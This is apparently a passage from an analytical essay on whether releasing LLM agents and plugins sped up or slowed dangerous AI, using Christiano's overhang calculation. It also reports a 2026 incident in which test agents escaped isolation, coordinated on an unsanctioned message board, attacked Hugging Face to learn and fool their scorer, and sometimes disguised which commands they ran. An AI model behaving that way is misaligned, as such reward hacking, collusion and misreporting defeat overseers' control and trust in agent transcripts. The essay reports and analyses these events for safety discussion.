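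Mowshowitz, posting as TheZvi, made this argument in his April 2023 piece on AutoGPT. His Plan A was for people not to turn their models into agents. He thought this had already failed, because people were doing it as fast as they could, and some were deliberately giving the agents terrible goals. Plan B was to build agents from the weak models of the day, so that people would encounter agents that grew more capable in small steps. He hoped this would provide "fire alarms", incidents frightening enough to make people correct their mistakes while the damage was still small.

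He also wanted people to actively look for dangerous behavior. He suggested putting an agent in an online game, telling it to collect as much gold as possible, and seeing whether it tried to take over the game's world. He also suggested that people say in advance what would worry them, such as an agent that could make a profit by itself, because otherwise each warning sign would be easy to explain away.

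Defenders of the plugin launch can argue that it reduced the overhang or that it changed almost nothing, but the more they rely on one argument, the weaker the other becomes. If API users had already done everything important, the overhang was shrinking without OpenAI's help, and the launch deserves little credit for reducing it. If the launch did reduce the overhang a lot, it must have brought into use capabilities that API users had not exploited.

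Mowshowitz was also writing about AutoGPT, not plugins, and he had criticised plugins harshly three weeks earlier. People can learn from a hobbyist's agent with few users at little risk of harm, but learning the same lesson from a product connected to subscribers' email does more harm.

### Half a day back, worth twice as much

Christiano tried to quantify the overhang in July 2023, while defending the publication of test results, a much narrower step than releasing plugins. The evaluations team at his Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent evaluator METR, was testing what language-model agents could do, and some people feared that publishing the results would help others build better agents. Christiano thought the team should share more. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harm from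 any acceleration.

He leaned towards thinking that better agents were good for safety, but said he would hesitate to speed up their development deliberately and would strongly discourage others from doing so as a way to improve safety.

Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they were investing only millions in agents, there would still be easy improvements to agents left to make, and people would make them quickly once spending rose. Making those improvements now speeds up AI progress today but leaves fewer for later, so progress is slower then. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days.

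He also thought an extra day would be more useful later, because researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones and because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. For technical research, he guessed that an extra day once AI was very powerful would be about twice as useful as a day in 2023, and often much more.

Let *c* be the number of days returned later for each day lost now, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect, measured in days of 2023, is

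*c* × *v* − 1

With Christiano's middle figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The gain exactly cancels the loss, which fits his ambivalence. Small changes in either figure decide the sign:

| Days returned later (*c*) | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

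The right-hand column is plausible. Christiano thought the value of a day for policy work had already more than doubled in a few years, and he expected it to double several more times. Someone who cares mostly about policy could therefore accept his estimate of *c* and conclude that speeding up agents was clearly good. But if none of the lost time is regained later, speeding up agents is a loss however valuable later days are.

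Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day simply brings powerful AI a day closer. He thought that it was positive for software and well below zero for computer chips. This matters for plugins, because a popular product can attract money to the whole industry. Suppose that half of a launch's effect went into agents, with half a day returned for each day, and half went into chips, with half a day more lost. The average return would be zero, and the launch would cost a full day for every day it accelerated. (The even split and the figure for chips are invented.)

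One reader argued that people who work on agents now get better at building them, so they would make faster use of stronger models later. That would lower *c*, perhaps below zero. Christiano had heard a similar claim about momentum and didn't believe it, but he admitted that the question wasn't simple. Another reader noticed that the calculation assumes the next jump in capability won't be catastrophic, since a catastrophe would leave no later period in which to regain the lost days.

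A third reader thought the main question was what people would have tried anyway. Testing a copy of ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is sensible if somebody is about to release the real thing, but building a better ChaosGPT than anyone would otherwise have built probably isn't. The sceptics make a similar comparison, but this reader also warned about companies that each build something because they expect the others to.

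### The objection about training

Christiano was also relaxed about agents because he considered programs like AutoGPT an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The model writes each step in words a person can read and picks steps a person would approve of. The work is also divided among simple parts, so a weaker model can do a given job. He thought such agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking occurred, where a model finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing the task.

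One commenter objected that AutoGPT did not actually work, and that companies would find a faster way to make agents that did. They would use end-to-end reinforcement learning on long tasks in complicated environments. Nobody designs the steps in between, so nobody can count on understanding them. The commenter thought this was among the worst ways to build agents for anyone hoping to align them. (The commenter still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.)

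Christiano replied that he expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He also expected trained models to keep reasoning in steps that at least looked human and to use tools through the same interfaces as people. This was reasonable in the summer of 2023. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, owed much of its success to its scaffold, and its creators had shown that the separate parts mattered.

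The commenter turned out to be more accurate about how companies would build agents. Within two years, OpenAI was training its main models to use tools in this way, and an incident in July 2026 showed what could go wrong.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on difficult tasks, some of them impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

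Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as an extended form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. The model behind most of the attack came from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. Increasingly elaborate cheating appeared during one run, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI thought this might have made the model more likely to cheat in the tests. The company also believed that agents had learned to contact each other without permission because it had trained them to work in teams.

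This is what the commenter had feared. The industry mostly stopped relying on agents built from readable steps, so Christiano's hope for them did not exactly fail. But anyone who supported agents in 2023 because of that hope was supporting a design that companies later replaced. The training explanation is OpenAI's own, and METR did not check it because the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week.

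Christiano was right that the agents would go on reasoning in words. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and could often see why an agent had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, some had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, which could make the transcripts much less useful as records. The investigators found small tests of this trick in about 7% of the transcripts.

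### Did anyone hear the fire alarm?

The Hugging Face attack was the sort of event Mowshowitz had hoped would come early. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and responded by locking away the model's weights, delaying its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and tightening its security. If nobody had built agents until models were stronger, the first such incident could have been far worse.

An internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board in late May. But when the agents' activity knocked out a shared system in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the board or understand its importance. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had set up another board. Plan B depends on people recognising the significance of a small incident, which took OpenAI, a company full of experts,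 almost two months.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, agents gradually grew stronger for three years, and a clear warning came only near the end of that time.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano has become much more worried. At the start of a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be unable to stop them.

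Christiano gave more detail in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development did not slow down. He wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

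These statements are about AI development in general and don't withdraw his 2023 estimates, but they change the values someone should use in the calculation today. If superintelligence could be a year away, today is already one of the valuable later days, so a day next year may be worth no more than a day now. In that case *v* is 1, and speeding things up is a loss for every value of *c* in his range. There is also less time left to recover anything lost. Someone can consistently think that accelerating agents was roughly neutral in 2023 and is a terrible idea in 2026.

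If the plugin launch delayed later progress, the delay would be happening about now, but nobody can observe whether it is. It may be short. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the choice of model explained far more of an agent's score than the choice of scaffold did, and much of the progress since 2023 has come from better training. That suggests the overhang that outsiders could use up by connecting GPT-4 to tools was fairly small. In that case, the launch did little to speed up dangerous AI or to make the later stages slower or safer.
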